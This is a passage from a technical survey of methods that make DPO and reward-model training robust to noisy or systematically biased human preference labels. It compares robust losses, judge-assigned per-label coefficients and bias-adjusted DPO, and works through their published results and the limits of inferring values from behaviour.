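UDPO has the same problem in the first group. Wang and colleagues extend their guarantee to error rates that vary from pair to pair, and suggest assuming a single flip rate no lower than any pair's. But the guarantee requires every pair's rate to be below one half, and a shared bias violates that condition on exactly the pairs it reverses. Raising the assumed rate to 40% as a precaution would make UDPO's preference for the worse response in the first group grow without limit, because UDPO would treat the 35% of labels that are correct as flips.

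Knowing the error rate for each group would solve the problem. With $\varepsilon=0.65$ in the first group, the formula gives $\frac{0.35-0.65}{1-1.3}=1$, but the labels alone are not enough to determine each group's rate.

### Results with random flips

Label smoothing has the weakest record. *The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) trained Zephyr-7B on human and GPT-4 Turbo preferences and found that cDPO scored below DPO at every flip rate from 5% to 75%. With 25% of the human labels flipped, for example, cDPO scored 6.28 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 6.73.

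This was a poor test of robustness, because DPO's score with human labels varied by less than 0.2 across all flip rates, even when three quarters of the labels were flipped. With no labels flipped, DPO scored slightly below the model it started from. The labels apparently had little effect on what the benchmark measures.

Later comparisons mostly agree with Devanathan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found that cDPO performed slightly worse than DPO on average for two models. In all six settings that Qu and colleagues tested, cDPO lost to DPO more often than it won. But Zhu and colleagues found that with 30% of AlpacaFarm labels flipped, LLaMA2-7B reached a win rate of 60.5% with cDPO and 56.8% with DPO.

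IPO's results vary even more between experiments. Wang and colleagues found that it beat DPO by about 10 points on average with Llama-3.2-3B, but it lost to DPO in all six settings that Qu and colleagues tested. Tuning may explain some of these differences, since Devanathan and colleagues raised IPO's score on human labels from 5.48 to 7.11 by tuning β.

The next table compares the newer methods with plain DPO. "Points" are percentage points of win rate, except for PACMR-DPO. Its figures are wins minus losses in direct comparisons with DPO, as a percentage of all comparisons. DPO-PRO's ranges cover three values of δ. AI models judged all the results.

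| Method | Model and training data | Errors | Compared with plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO | Phi-3-mini, UltraFeedback | Uniform, 30% | 0.5 to 1.2 points worse |
| DPO-PRO | Phi-3-mini, UltraFeedback | Uniform, 60% | 0.3 to 2.3 points better |
| UDPO | Llama-3.2-3B, HH | Random, 20% | 10.0 points better |
| UDPO | Llama-3.2-3B, HH | Random, 40% | 15.8 points better |
| UDPO | Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR summaries | Random, 40% | 16.8 points better |
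| PACMR-DPO | Llama-2-7B, TL;DR summaries | Random, 40% | 50 points more wins than losses |
| PACMR-DPO | Llama-2-7B, HH | Random, 40% | 24 points more wins than losses |
| PLC-DPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | Random, 30% | 61.9% win rate against DPO trained without added flips |

At 60% noise, most labels favour the worse response, so a more cautious method does better simply by learning less. DPO-PRO's advantage at that level is therefore not evidence that it recovered the true preferences. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also tested the method on a practical task, writing reward functions that decide which mothers in a health programme receive a phone call. With 30% uniform noise, DPO-PRO's allocations scored higher than DPO's on human-designed reward functions, with scores between 5,791 and 5,905 compared with 5,707.

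DPO-PRO also had the best score on that measure without added noise, and every DPO-based method scored higher with noise than without it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original GPT-4o-mini labels were already unreliable and that the added noise reduced overfitting.

UDPO also gained 5 to 14 points with no added flips. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to errors already in the data, but a loss that limits overfitting could produce the same improvement on clean labels. UDPO's lead over other robust losses was smaller than its lead over DPO. For Llama-3.2-3B, UDPO averaged 85.9%, Dr. DPO 85.3% and rDPO 84.7%, and Dr. DPO scored higher than UDPO on summaries when 40% of labels were flipped.

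Results for PACMR-DPO suggest that detecting flipped labels does not fully explain its improvement over DPO. On summaries with 20% flips, its weighting network gave unflipped pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On HH with 40% flips, the averages were almost the same, at 0.52 and 0.50, yet the policy still beat DPO. A fixed weight of $\sigma(\Delta)$, which requires no network training, did nearly as well in that setting.

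The PLC-DPO result comes from only 80 prompts in the Vicuna benchmark, and the win rate was higher with 20% of labels flipped (71.3%) than with 5% (66.9%), so differences of a few points mean little. Across 57 combinations of data, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO averaged a 60.5% win rate against DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

### Errors that depend on the quality gap

All of these tests add errors regardless of content, although several of the papers mention bias as a motivation. Wang and colleagues list social bias among the causes of wrong labels, and Liang and colleagues cite annotators' cognitive biases, but both assume a uniform flip rate for their main results.

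Zhu and colleagues also tested errors that depend on content. Their method, PORT, weights each token position separately, giving less weight where the rejected response's token ranks well above the chosen response's token in probability. They trained on HH with 40% label noise, first with random flips and then with flips that were more likely when the two responses were closer in quality. The table gives win rates according to a GPT judge.

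| Method | Random flips | Flips concentrated on close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| SamS (filters the data) | 60.1% | 57.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 61.8% | 58.5% |
| PORT | 65.9% | 62.5% |

The three robust methods still outperformed DPO, but each one's lead shrank by about 3 points. Even this test does not involve a directional bias, because the errors do not favour any attribute. The flip probability also stays below one half on every pair, so most annotators would still choose the better response.

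### When the surprising labels are the correct ones

One could argue that these losses also help against bias, because a biased label is still a wrong label. If the policy has learned from other pairs what good answers look like, it should assign a low probability to a label that favors a padded answer, and the loss should give that label less weight.

Loss functions built to tolerate wrong labels can work when biased labels are rare. In the Pythia experiment with length-dependent flips, Dr. DPO beat DPO at a flip rate of 10% but not at higher rates.

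Discounting surprising labels strengthens whichever answer the majority prefers. For a pair with many labels and β′ above 1, Dr. DPO raises the odds of that answer to the power $\frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}$, so β′ = 2 squares them. This helps against random flips. When 20% of labels are flipped, squaring raises the learned quality gap from 0.57 to 1.14, much closer to the true gap of 1. But when the majority is wrong, Dr. DPO strengthens the wrong answer in the same way.

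The next table shows the results of applying the losses to the two groups of pairs from the concentrated-error example, assuming unlimited labels and a policy that can take any form. A positive number means the policy favours the better response. ROPO's figures are for its loss without the filter.

| Loss | Pairs flipped 65% of the time | Pairs flipped 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.62 | 2.94 |
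| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | −0.36 | 1.21 |
| rDPO and UDPO, ε = 0.2 | −1.10 | no limit |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | −1.24 | 5.89 |
| ROPO, α = 6 | −1.84 | 4.84 |
| DPO-PRO, δ = 0.1 | 0 | 2.00 |

DPO-PRO is the only loss here that stops favouring the worse response, and it would still favour it if δ were slightly smaller. It works by ignoring close votes, including those where the majority is right. It would not help if 80% of annotators shared the bias.

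In this example, the labels with the largest losses are the 5% of the second group's labels that are wrong, so a light filter on high-loss labels removes only mistakes. A stronger filter starts to remove the minority labels in the first group, which are correct. Of all labels, 12.5% go against the majority in their group, and 70% of those are correct. PLC-DPO could do more damage than a filter, because it can reverse these correct labels instead of dropping them.

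PLC-DPO judges a label by how the policy has changed relative to the reference. That change is zero for every pair when training starts, so PLC-DPO can check a label only against what the policy has learned from the other labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be misleading when the policy and the reference share systematic errors. PACMR-DPO's translation test has a similar weakness. It rewords the prompt but leaves both responses unchanged, so a policy that always prefers the longer response would pass perfectly.

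No loss that uses only the labels and the policy's own predictions can correct for biased labels in general. If 65% of annotators choose the longer response, the labels are the same whether that response is better or the annotators are biased toward length, so the loss produces the same policy in both cases.

Qu and colleagues prove that a suitable weight for each possible label can recover the clean DPO solution even if the errors depend on content. The proof requires trusted labels to choose the weights, but PACMR-DPO uses the translation test instead. With random flips, it did about as well as a version that used clean labels. If labelers shared a bias, however, trusted labels would be the only part of the procedure that could reveal the majority's error.

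## Giving each comparison its own coefficient

Horter and colleagues ask a language model whether each choice looks like the product of a cognitive bias, which adds information from outside the labels. Labels that look biased then get a lower rationality coefficient ρ in reward-model training. Varying ρ across labels can change the learned rankings, which a single global ρ cannot do.

### From a bias score to a coefficient

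For each label, the judge sees the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice. It estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, and a logistic function turns this score into a coefficient:

$$\rho = \sigma\big(k\,(\theta - D)\big)$$

The threshold $\theta$ is the bias score at which ρ equals one half, and the steepness $k$ sets how quickly ρ falls around it. With $k=10$ and $\theta=0.5$, a score of 0.3 gives ρ = 0.88 and a score of 0.7 gives ρ = 0.12. The reward model minimises the usual loss, with a separate $\rho_i$ for each label.

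### How a correct minority can outweigh a biased majority

Horter and colleagues' loss implies a condition on how different the coefficients must be, though they do not state it. The calculation below is not from their paper.

Suppose $n_b$ annotators choose the biased response in a pair and $n_c$ choose the correct one, with coefficients $\rho_b$ and $\rho_c$. Let $d$ be the learned reward of the correct response minus that of the biased one. The loss for the pair is

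$$L(d) = -n_c\log\sigma(\rho_c d) - n_b\log\sigma(-\rho_b d)$$

This function is convex, so its slope at $d=0$ shows on which side the minimum lies. The slope there is $\tfrac12(n_b\rho_b - n_c\rho_c)$. The correct response therefore gets the higher reward exactly when

$$\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_b} > \frac{n_b}{n_c}$$

If biased choices outnumber correct ones three to one, correct choices need a coefficient more than three times as large. The table applies this to three pairs of bias scores, with $k=10$ and $\theta=0.5$.

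| Score of biased choices | Score of correct choices | Ratio of coefficients | Learned lead of the correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.65 | −1.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | −2.2 |

Equal coefficients always fail when most labels are biased, whatever their value. A judge that leans only slightly in the right direction fails too.

The threshold's position also matters. Horter and colleagues used $k=30$ and $\theta=0.40$ in their larger experiment. With these settings, scores of 0.50 and 0.45 give a ratio of 3.8, which is enough, but scores of 0.35 and 0.30 give only 1.2. Below the threshold every ρ is close to 1, so the judge's distinctions have little effect.

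If every annotator chooses the biased response, no positive coefficient helps, because there are no correct labels to outweigh the biased ones. When each pair has only one label, the correct labels have to come from other pairs that the reward model treats alike.

### Scoring the choice instead of the scenario

A judge could instead estimate how likely a question is to mislead people, and lower ρ for every label on misleading questions. Horter and colleagues argue that this would waste the best evidence. If an annotator with statistical training picks the bank teller in the Linda problem, they have correctly answered a question that fools most people, and their label should get a high ρ.

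In an appendix they test the formula $\rho=\sigma\big(k\,D_s\,(c-D)\big)$, where $D_s$ is the judge's score for the scenario and $c$ is a threshold. They compare it with versions that use only one of the scores. These are the results on BRU, the smaller of their two datasets:

| Scores used to set ρ | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choice only | 54.6% |
| Choice and scenario | 50.2% |
| Scenario only | 9.4% |
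| None (ρ = 1) | 9.9% |

The ratio condition explains why the scenario score fails on its own. In the version that used only this score, Horter's team replaced the scores of individual choices with their average, so correct and biased labels on the same question got the same ρ and the majority label prevailed.

They also conclude that adding the scenario score does harm, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference is 4.4 points, less than the 4.8 points that one prompt is worth on the 21-prompt test. In the main BRU experiment, the choice score alone reached 49.2%, slightly below the 50.2% reached with both scores here.

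Scoring the choice can imply probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In the first row of the earlier table, the learned lead of 1.4 implies that annotators choose the correct response 78% of the time and the biased one 46% of the time. The formula is therefore no longer a model of how people choose, and ρ works as a kind of weight on the label. A proper choice model would need the same ρ for both possible choices, but then the learned reward would again favor the response most annotators chose. A choice model with an explicit bias parameter avoids this problem.

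### Experiments with simulated annotators

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to elicit biased answers. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the BRU dataset, a set of 205 multiple-choice questions that a psychologist developed with help from a medical data expert. The questions cover eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy, the sunk cost fallacy and anchoring, and each has a correct answer.

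The larger set, which Horter and colleagues call CogBias, comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o generated the set's 30,000 tests by filling in templates for 30 biases with details from 200 management scenarios. Each test has two versions that differ only in the part meant to cause the bias. In one example, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on a promotion. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%.

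No budget share is objectively right in such a test, so Malberg and colleagues measure bias as the shift between the two answers. Horter and colleagues treat the least biased option by this measure as correct, so "accuracy" on CogBias means resisting the manipulation. Horter and colleagues excluded stereotyping because it is a social bias, which left 29,000 tests. Malberg and colleagues had asked people not to train models on the dataset, but gave permission for this study.

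The researchers simulated the annotators. For each question, they paired the correct option with a biased one and, by default, created three labels favouring the biased option and one favouring the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, starting from the open model Mistral-7B. They then used the reward model to train a policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to each prompt. They kept the KL coefficient β at 0.04 throughout.

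The table gives accuracy on 2,900 CogBias test prompts. Before training, Mistral-7B scored 42.4%.

| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed ρ = 1 | ρ from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |
| Varies between questions | 49.3% | 83.7% |

When biased labels outnumbered correct ones three to one, fixed coefficients of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than a coefficient of 1.0. Random coefficients also left accuracy at about 1.8%. Horter and colleagues drew one random value per question, so all labels on a question still had the same coefficient ρ. Accuracy fell far below the 25% share of correct labels because policy training amplifies the reward model's preference for the biased option.

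On BRU, the judge-based policy scored 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% for the policies trained with fixed and random coefficients. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with 21 test prompts that difference is not statistically significant. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. The method did little or no damage elsewhere. The Mistral policy's score on TruthfulQA changed by −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 0.

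The policy chose between A and B, so guessing would score about 50%. The untrained models scored slightly below that, which makes the improvements over them larger than the improvements over guessing. With five biased labels for every unbiased one, the judge-based policy was barely better than guessing. Horter and colleagues also report that training on BRU raised accuracy on CogBias anchoring questions from 37.7% to 44.3%. This suggests some transfer between datasets, but the result is still below chance.

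### The judge supplies the correction

On BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking was the judge, and it gave the biased choice a higher score than the correct one in 98.0% of pairs. CogBias was too large for this, so a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared the two responses in both orders and picked the more biased one. After calibration, it was right on 82.2% of held-out pairs.

The calibration used 20 annotated examples for each type of bias, or 580 in total. If the judge's scores for a type systematically pointed in the wrong direction, Horter and colleagues inverted them. Twenty examples are plenty to find the direction of a fairly accurate judge's scores. But a judge with 55% accuracy would get most of a sample of 20 wrong about a quarter of the time, and its scores might then be inverted by mistake.

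Horter and colleagues write that the system learned to avoid biases without "privileged information about the bias". This claim seems too strong for CogBias, because the calibration requires knowing which bias each question tests and which response is biased, at least for the 580 examples. The researchers also chose $k$ and $\theta$ using validation data with known answers.

The improvement over fixed ρ depended heavily on the judge's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 29 types of bias. The policy improved by more than 80 points for the 21 types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate.

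The ratio condition predicts much of this pattern. When biased and correct labels are equally common, the learned order should be right whenever the judge gives the biased choice the higher score. The judge did so on 82.2% of pairs, and the policy's accuracy was 82.7%. The close match may be partly luck, because the reward model also generalises between questions. But accuracy also falls as biased labels become more common, which the condition predicts because fewer pairs then meet the required ratio.

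Horter and colleagues argue that the method tolerates an unreliable judge. They added random noise to the scores until the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They then divided the average difference in ρ on pairs the judge got right by the average difference on pairs it got wrong. This ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12, and they take any value above 1 to mean that the method does more good than harm. But they did not train new models on the noisy scores. A ratio above 1 is also a much weaker requirement than a threefold difference in coefficients between correct and biased labels.

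With its steepness set to $k=100$, BRU is close to a filter. A score 0.05 above the threshold gives ρ = 0.007 and a score 0.05 below it gives ρ = 0.993, so labels that look biased have almost no effect on training. The study doesn't compare BRU with the obvious alternatives of deleting those labels or replacing the annotators' choices with the judge's. On both datasets the judge identified the biased response more reliably than the trained policy avoided it, so training on the judge's own choices might have worked better.

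A judge could also share the annotators' biases. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers consistent with the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

But a model may recognise a bias that it doesn't avoid. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 33.2% of the BRU questions correctly by default. When it was told which bias to look for, accuracy rose to 79.0%. GPT-4o identified the exact bias in 65% of questions without being told. The judge in Horter and colleagues' method has the easier task of recognising bias, since it is asked about bias directly.

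Ordinary preference data would probably be harder for the judge. In these experiments, one response in every pair was biased by design, and for BRU a language model chose that response as the best match for a named bias. In ordinary data, two answers to a chat request can differ in accuracy, tone and length at once, and the annotator's reason for choosing one may not be apparent from either answer.

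### Overruling what people chose

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what is true despite people's explicit choices risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts help people decide quickly, but language models do not have the same time limits. Users may also accept a model's biased answer with little questioning.

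This reply is convincing for the Linda problem, because the popular answer breaks a rule of probability that most annotators would presumably accept. It is weaker for some of the biases in CogBias, such as loss aversion (disliking a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain) and hyperbolic discounting (giving disproportionate weight to immediate rewards). A person could have either preference without being mistaken about anything. Zhong and colleagues also reject the goal of removing all cognitive biases, because they consider some to be efficient shortcuts.

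Psychology experiments show that an error is common in a type of situation, but the method has to determine whether a particular annotator made it. It relies on the judge for this, and the judge's accuracy was close to chance on four types of bias. A developer could reduce the risk of misjudging annotators by showing them the suspected error and letting them choose again.

### Two meanings of a coefficient in DPO

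This method can also be applied directly to DPO. Each label's $\rho_i$ multiplies β in the loss, just as a global ρ would, and under ideal conditions the resulting policy is the same as in two-stage RLHF.

However, the DPO loss contains only the product $\rho_i\beta$, so the same number could be a KL coefficient $\beta_i$ that varies between pairs. A suspicious label should get a low coefficient if the coefficient expresses trust in the label, but a high one if it is a KL penalty, so that the policy changes little on that prompt. Two-stage training avoids this ambiguity because $\rho_i$ affects only the reward model and $\beta$ only the policy.

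$\beta_i$ also makes sense as a KL coefficient only if all pairs with the same prompt share it. Suppose a prompt has three responses. The reward difference between the first and third must equal the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third. Differences in log-ratios add up the same way. If each pair has a different $\beta_i$ multiplying its log-ratio difference, both sums can't generally hold at once, and no single reward function fits the policy.

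Published work is divided on the direction. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β in DPO as stronger pressure from the preferences, while Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, associate a smaller β with more aggressive updates. A larger β speeds up the early steps but lowers the final margin, and Kruzhilov combines the two effects by assuming that training effectively stops once the slope of a pair's loss falls below a tolerance $\tau$. The policy's log-odds for the chosen response have then risen, relative to the reference, by

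$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big)$$

When β is below $2\tau$, the policy never starts to move. The margin $m$ is largest when β is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks as β increases further. Kruzhilov found this pattern when he trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent. The final KL divergence per token was close to zero at the smallest β, 0.83 at β = 0.002, and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

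### Coefficients from the training data

β-DPO, a 2024 method, uses no outside judge. Wu and colleagues started from an experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. On Anthropic's HH comparisons, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. They then replaced the rejected responses with another small model's output, so that the responses in each pair differed more in quality. On these data, a larger β tended to help.

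β-DPO therefore adjusts β for each training batch according to the average gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1+\alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\bar M$ is the average gap in the batch, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta_0=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a batch whose average gap is 1 above the running average gets $\beta=0.15$. The method also trains on only 80% of each batch, favouring pairs whose gaps are close to the running average.

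On HH, β-DPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 51.5% to 57.1%. Giving each pair its own β by the same rule worked badly. When 40% of the data consisted of pairs with large quality differences, the win rate was 29.2% with DPO, 34.9% with batch-level β, and 16.8% with pair-level β. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outliers, which got extreme values of β.

Pair-level coefficients can be stable under a different rule. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) estimates for each pair how the policy would change if β were slightly smaller or larger. It adopts the smaller or larger value for that pair if doing so would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly. Each adjustment is small, and the method reuses probabilities that DPO has already computed. It outperformed β-DPO on general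 chatbot benchmarks.

Neither method can identify a bias that most annotators share. β-DPO gives every label in a batch the same β, whether the label is biased or correct. Its filter may also remove correct labels once the policy has learned the bias, as may other filters that rely on the policy. The method of Lee and colleagues checks for better separation between the two responses in the direction of the label, even when the label is wrong.

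Two related methods have the same limitation of not correcting for errors that most people share. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) learns a scaling parameter for each comparison in reward learning, based on how evenly people's preferences are split, so it treats a biased majority of 90% as a clear preference. *MixDPO* (2026) models preference strength as a random variable across a population, which accounts only for differences between people.

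### Coefficients from language-model annotations

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, bring an outside judge into DPO. Before training, three language models examine each pair and its label, using three versions of the instructions. They rate from 0 to 1 how large the difference between the responses is and how confident they are that the label is justified. The instructions tell them not to count length as a virtue and to give low confidence when a label is debatable or may be wrong. The product $g$ of the two ratings determines the coefficient:

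$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27\,g$$

A difference of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.5 gives $g=0.4$ and $\beta_i=0.138$. The final coefficient combines the nine answers by taking each model's median over instructions and then averaging those medians.

Horter and colleagues' score depends only on whether the choice looks biased, whereas $g$ also depends on the size of the difference. A correct label on a close pair can therefore get as low a coefficient as a wrong label on a clear pair.

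He and colleagues intend a larger $\beta_i$ to enforce a label more strongly. They prove that this is not equivalent to multiplying the pair's loss by a fixed weight, because $\beta_i$ also determines how soon the loss levels off as the margin $m$ grows. The table shows the upward push on the margin, $\beta_i\,\sigma(-\beta_i m)$, for the smallest and largest $\beta_i$ in their range. With fixed weights, the ratio between the two pushes would be 10 at every margin.

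| Margin m | Push with β = 0.3 | Push with β = 0.03 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.286 | 0.017 | 17 |
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.015 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.0007 | 0.011 | 0.07 |

A trusted label has ten times the influence of a distrusted one at the start of training, but the distrusted label keeps increasing the margin long after the trusted one has almost stopped. With the tolerance of about 0.0006 that Kruzhilov estimated for his own runs, his formula gives a final margin of 21 for β = 0.3 and 130 for β = 0.03. The tolerance depends on the optimiser and the learning rate, so these margins would differ in He and colleagues' setup. Still, a low $\beta_i$ reliably reduces a label's influence only if training is short or if labels that are trusted more move the margin in the opposite direction.

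Weighting the losses would be more predictable. In the earlier example with a coefficient ratio of 7.4, weighting the losses by the same factor gives the correct response a lead of 0.9 instead of 1.4. The condition for ranking the responses correctly is the same, and the result depends only on the ratio of the weights.

He and colleagues trained four models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, statistically corrected for the AI judge's preference for longer answers. For ordinary DPO, the researchers tried β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and kept the best result.

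| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 4.8 | 39.0 | 13.7 | 30.7 |
| Random β for each pair | 6.0 | 39.4 | not reported | 32.0 |
| DPO, best global β | 7.5 | 41.1 | 32.6 | 34.8 |
| SP²DPO, all nine answers combined | 6.8 | 41.0 | not reported | 34.2 |
| SP²DPO, best version | 7.6 | 42.2 | 31.2 | 34.2 |

The combined version did better than random coefficients on all three models where He and colleagues report both, so the annotations probably carry useful information, though some of the advantage could come from a different average β. Tuned DPO still did slightly better than the combined version on all three. The best version of SP²DPO beat tuned DPO on two of the four models, by 0.1 and 1.1 points. But the researchers used the benchmark itself to pick that version from at least nine combinations of annotator and instructions,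 while they tuned DPO over only three values of β.

The main practical benefit is that a developer can skip the search for a good β and inspect each pair's coefficient before training. Whether SP²DPO also corrects biased labels is unknown, because He and colleagues did not add known bias to the data. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so the experiment also provides little evidence about human annotators.

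## Separating the bias from the reward

Giving each comparison its own coefficient helps only if a judge can tell which labels are biased. A developer who already suspects that annotators favour a certain attribute can instead include the bias in the model of how people choose, and estimate its size together with the reward. Ferrara and colleagues do this in Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), which adds one number per annotator or a single number for all of them.

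### A bias term in the DPO loss

The developer first declares an attribute that a program can detect, such as Markdown formatting. As in the earlier model of directional bias, let $a(x,y)$ be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 otherwise. BA-DPO gives each annotator $k$ a separate bonus, so that the annotator compares perceived rewards of the form

$$r^*(x,y) + b_k\,a(x,y)$$

where $b_k$ is that annotator's bias.

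The DPO derivation survives this change because the bonus is simply added to the reward. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ still cancels, and the bonus remains as a separate term. (A bias that multiplied the reward would not separate in this way.) The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BA\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta + b_k\,(a_w - a_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is again the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $a_w$ and $a_l$ show which of them has the attribute. Training fits the policy and the biases together. The developer then deploys the policy without the biases. If every $b_k$ is zero, the loss is ordinary DPO.

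In the earlier example, $y_1$ is better by 0.5, but the longer $y_2$ gets a bonus of 1.0. The labels therefore give $y_1$ log-odds of −0.5, and DPO learns the wrong order. If the loss includes the bias of 1.0, the same labels fit an implicit reward difference of +0.5, because 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. The policy then learns the right order, even though most of the labels are wrong.

The upward push on $\Delta$ from each label is now $\sigma\big(-\Delta - b_k(a_w - a_l)\big)$. When $\Delta = 0$ and $b_k = 1$, DPO would give every label a push of 0.50. BA-DPO reduces the push to 0.27 when only the chosen response has the attribute, since the bias already explains part of that choice. It raises the push to 0.73 when only the rejected response has the attribute, because the annotator chose against the bias. The push stays at 0.50 when both responses have the attribute or neither does.

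### What the labels can determine

The calculation above assumed that the bias was known. Ferrara and colleagues prove how much the labels alone reveal about it. Mixed pairs are again those in which exactly one response has the attribute. The theorem has four premises:

- The model of choice is the one above, with a fixed bias for each annotator.
- The reward can be any function of the prompt and the response.
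- Mixed pairs connect the annotators. Two annotators are linked if they both judged the same mixed pair, and a chain of links must join every annotator to every other.
- The loss has a minimum. If an annotator chose the response with the attribute in every mixed pair, the estimate of that annotator's bias would grow without limit.

Under these premises, the probability of each label and the difference between any two annotators' biases are the same in all the best-fitting solutions, but the average bias varies from one solution to another.

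Suppose that on one mixed pair, two annotators' log-odds of choosing the response with the attribute are 1.5 and 0.5. Both are judging the same two responses, so the quality gap is the same for both and their biases must differ by 1. Chains of shared pairs extend this comparison to annotators who never judged the same pair. But the quality gap could be 0, with biases of 1.5 and 0.5, or 1, with biases of 0.5 and −0.5. In general, adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtracting $c$ from every bias changes no choice probability.

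If everyone overvalues an attribute, the labels are therefore the same as if the attribute were worth more. Collecting more labels does not distinguish the two cases, and neither does comparing responses that both have the attribute, because $c$ cancels.

The choice of $c$ strongly affects the policy. Moving $c$ from the biases into the reward multiplies the odds of a response with the attribute, relative to the same response without it, by $e^{c/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a shift of 0.1 multiplies these odds by 2.7, and a shift of 0.5 by 148.

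### Inferring values from behaviour

This is a mild case of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even perfect knowledge of that behaviour rules out no reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed actions.

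Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A person who successfully pursues a reward behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite but always chooses the actions that are worst for getting it. Describing the second person takes only two extra minus signs, so simplicity cannot separate a reward from its negative. Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.

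These results assume a programming language in which basic operations have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones, but their argument for this is informal.

They conclude that inferring values requires "normative assumptions", which cannot come from observation. BA-DPO relies on strong ones. It assumes that people tend to choose the response they consider better, apart from a fixed bonus for an attribute that the developer has named. This rules out the person who plans backwards, so only $c$ remains undetermined. Fixing $c$ takes one more assumption.

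Assumptions of this kind can be enough to learn a bias in simple settings. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence as they moved through small grid worlds. A neural network learned how the agents planned, on the assumption that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. One version also assumed that the agents were close to optimal, so its network was first trained to imitate an optimal planner. Another version learned the agents' planning from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner collected when it used the inferred rewards, averaged over 12 types of agent.

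| Assumption about the agent | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Fixed: noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Fixed: optimal | 67.0% |
| Learned planner, with neither aid | 2.6% |

Learning the bias failed completely without known rewards or a sensible starting point. Shah and colleagues were cautious about the approach because the network was only an approximate planner. For an unbiased agent, replacing the network with an exact planning algorithm raised the score from about 87% to 98.1%, a bigger gain than learning most of the biases had brought. But when the agent made random errors, the exact algorithm scored only 8.7%. BA-DPO avoids the performance loss from an approximate planner because it models each annotator's bias as a single number.

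### Fixing the shared bias

By default, Ferrara and colleagues anchor the policy to the reference. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference and every bias at zero. The bias parameters have a much higher learning rate than the policy, so most of the shared preference ends up in them, and the policy keeps roughly the reference's rate of the attribute. The loss is the same for every value of $c$, so the starting point provides the assumption needed to choose one, as in Shah and colleagues' near-optimal version.

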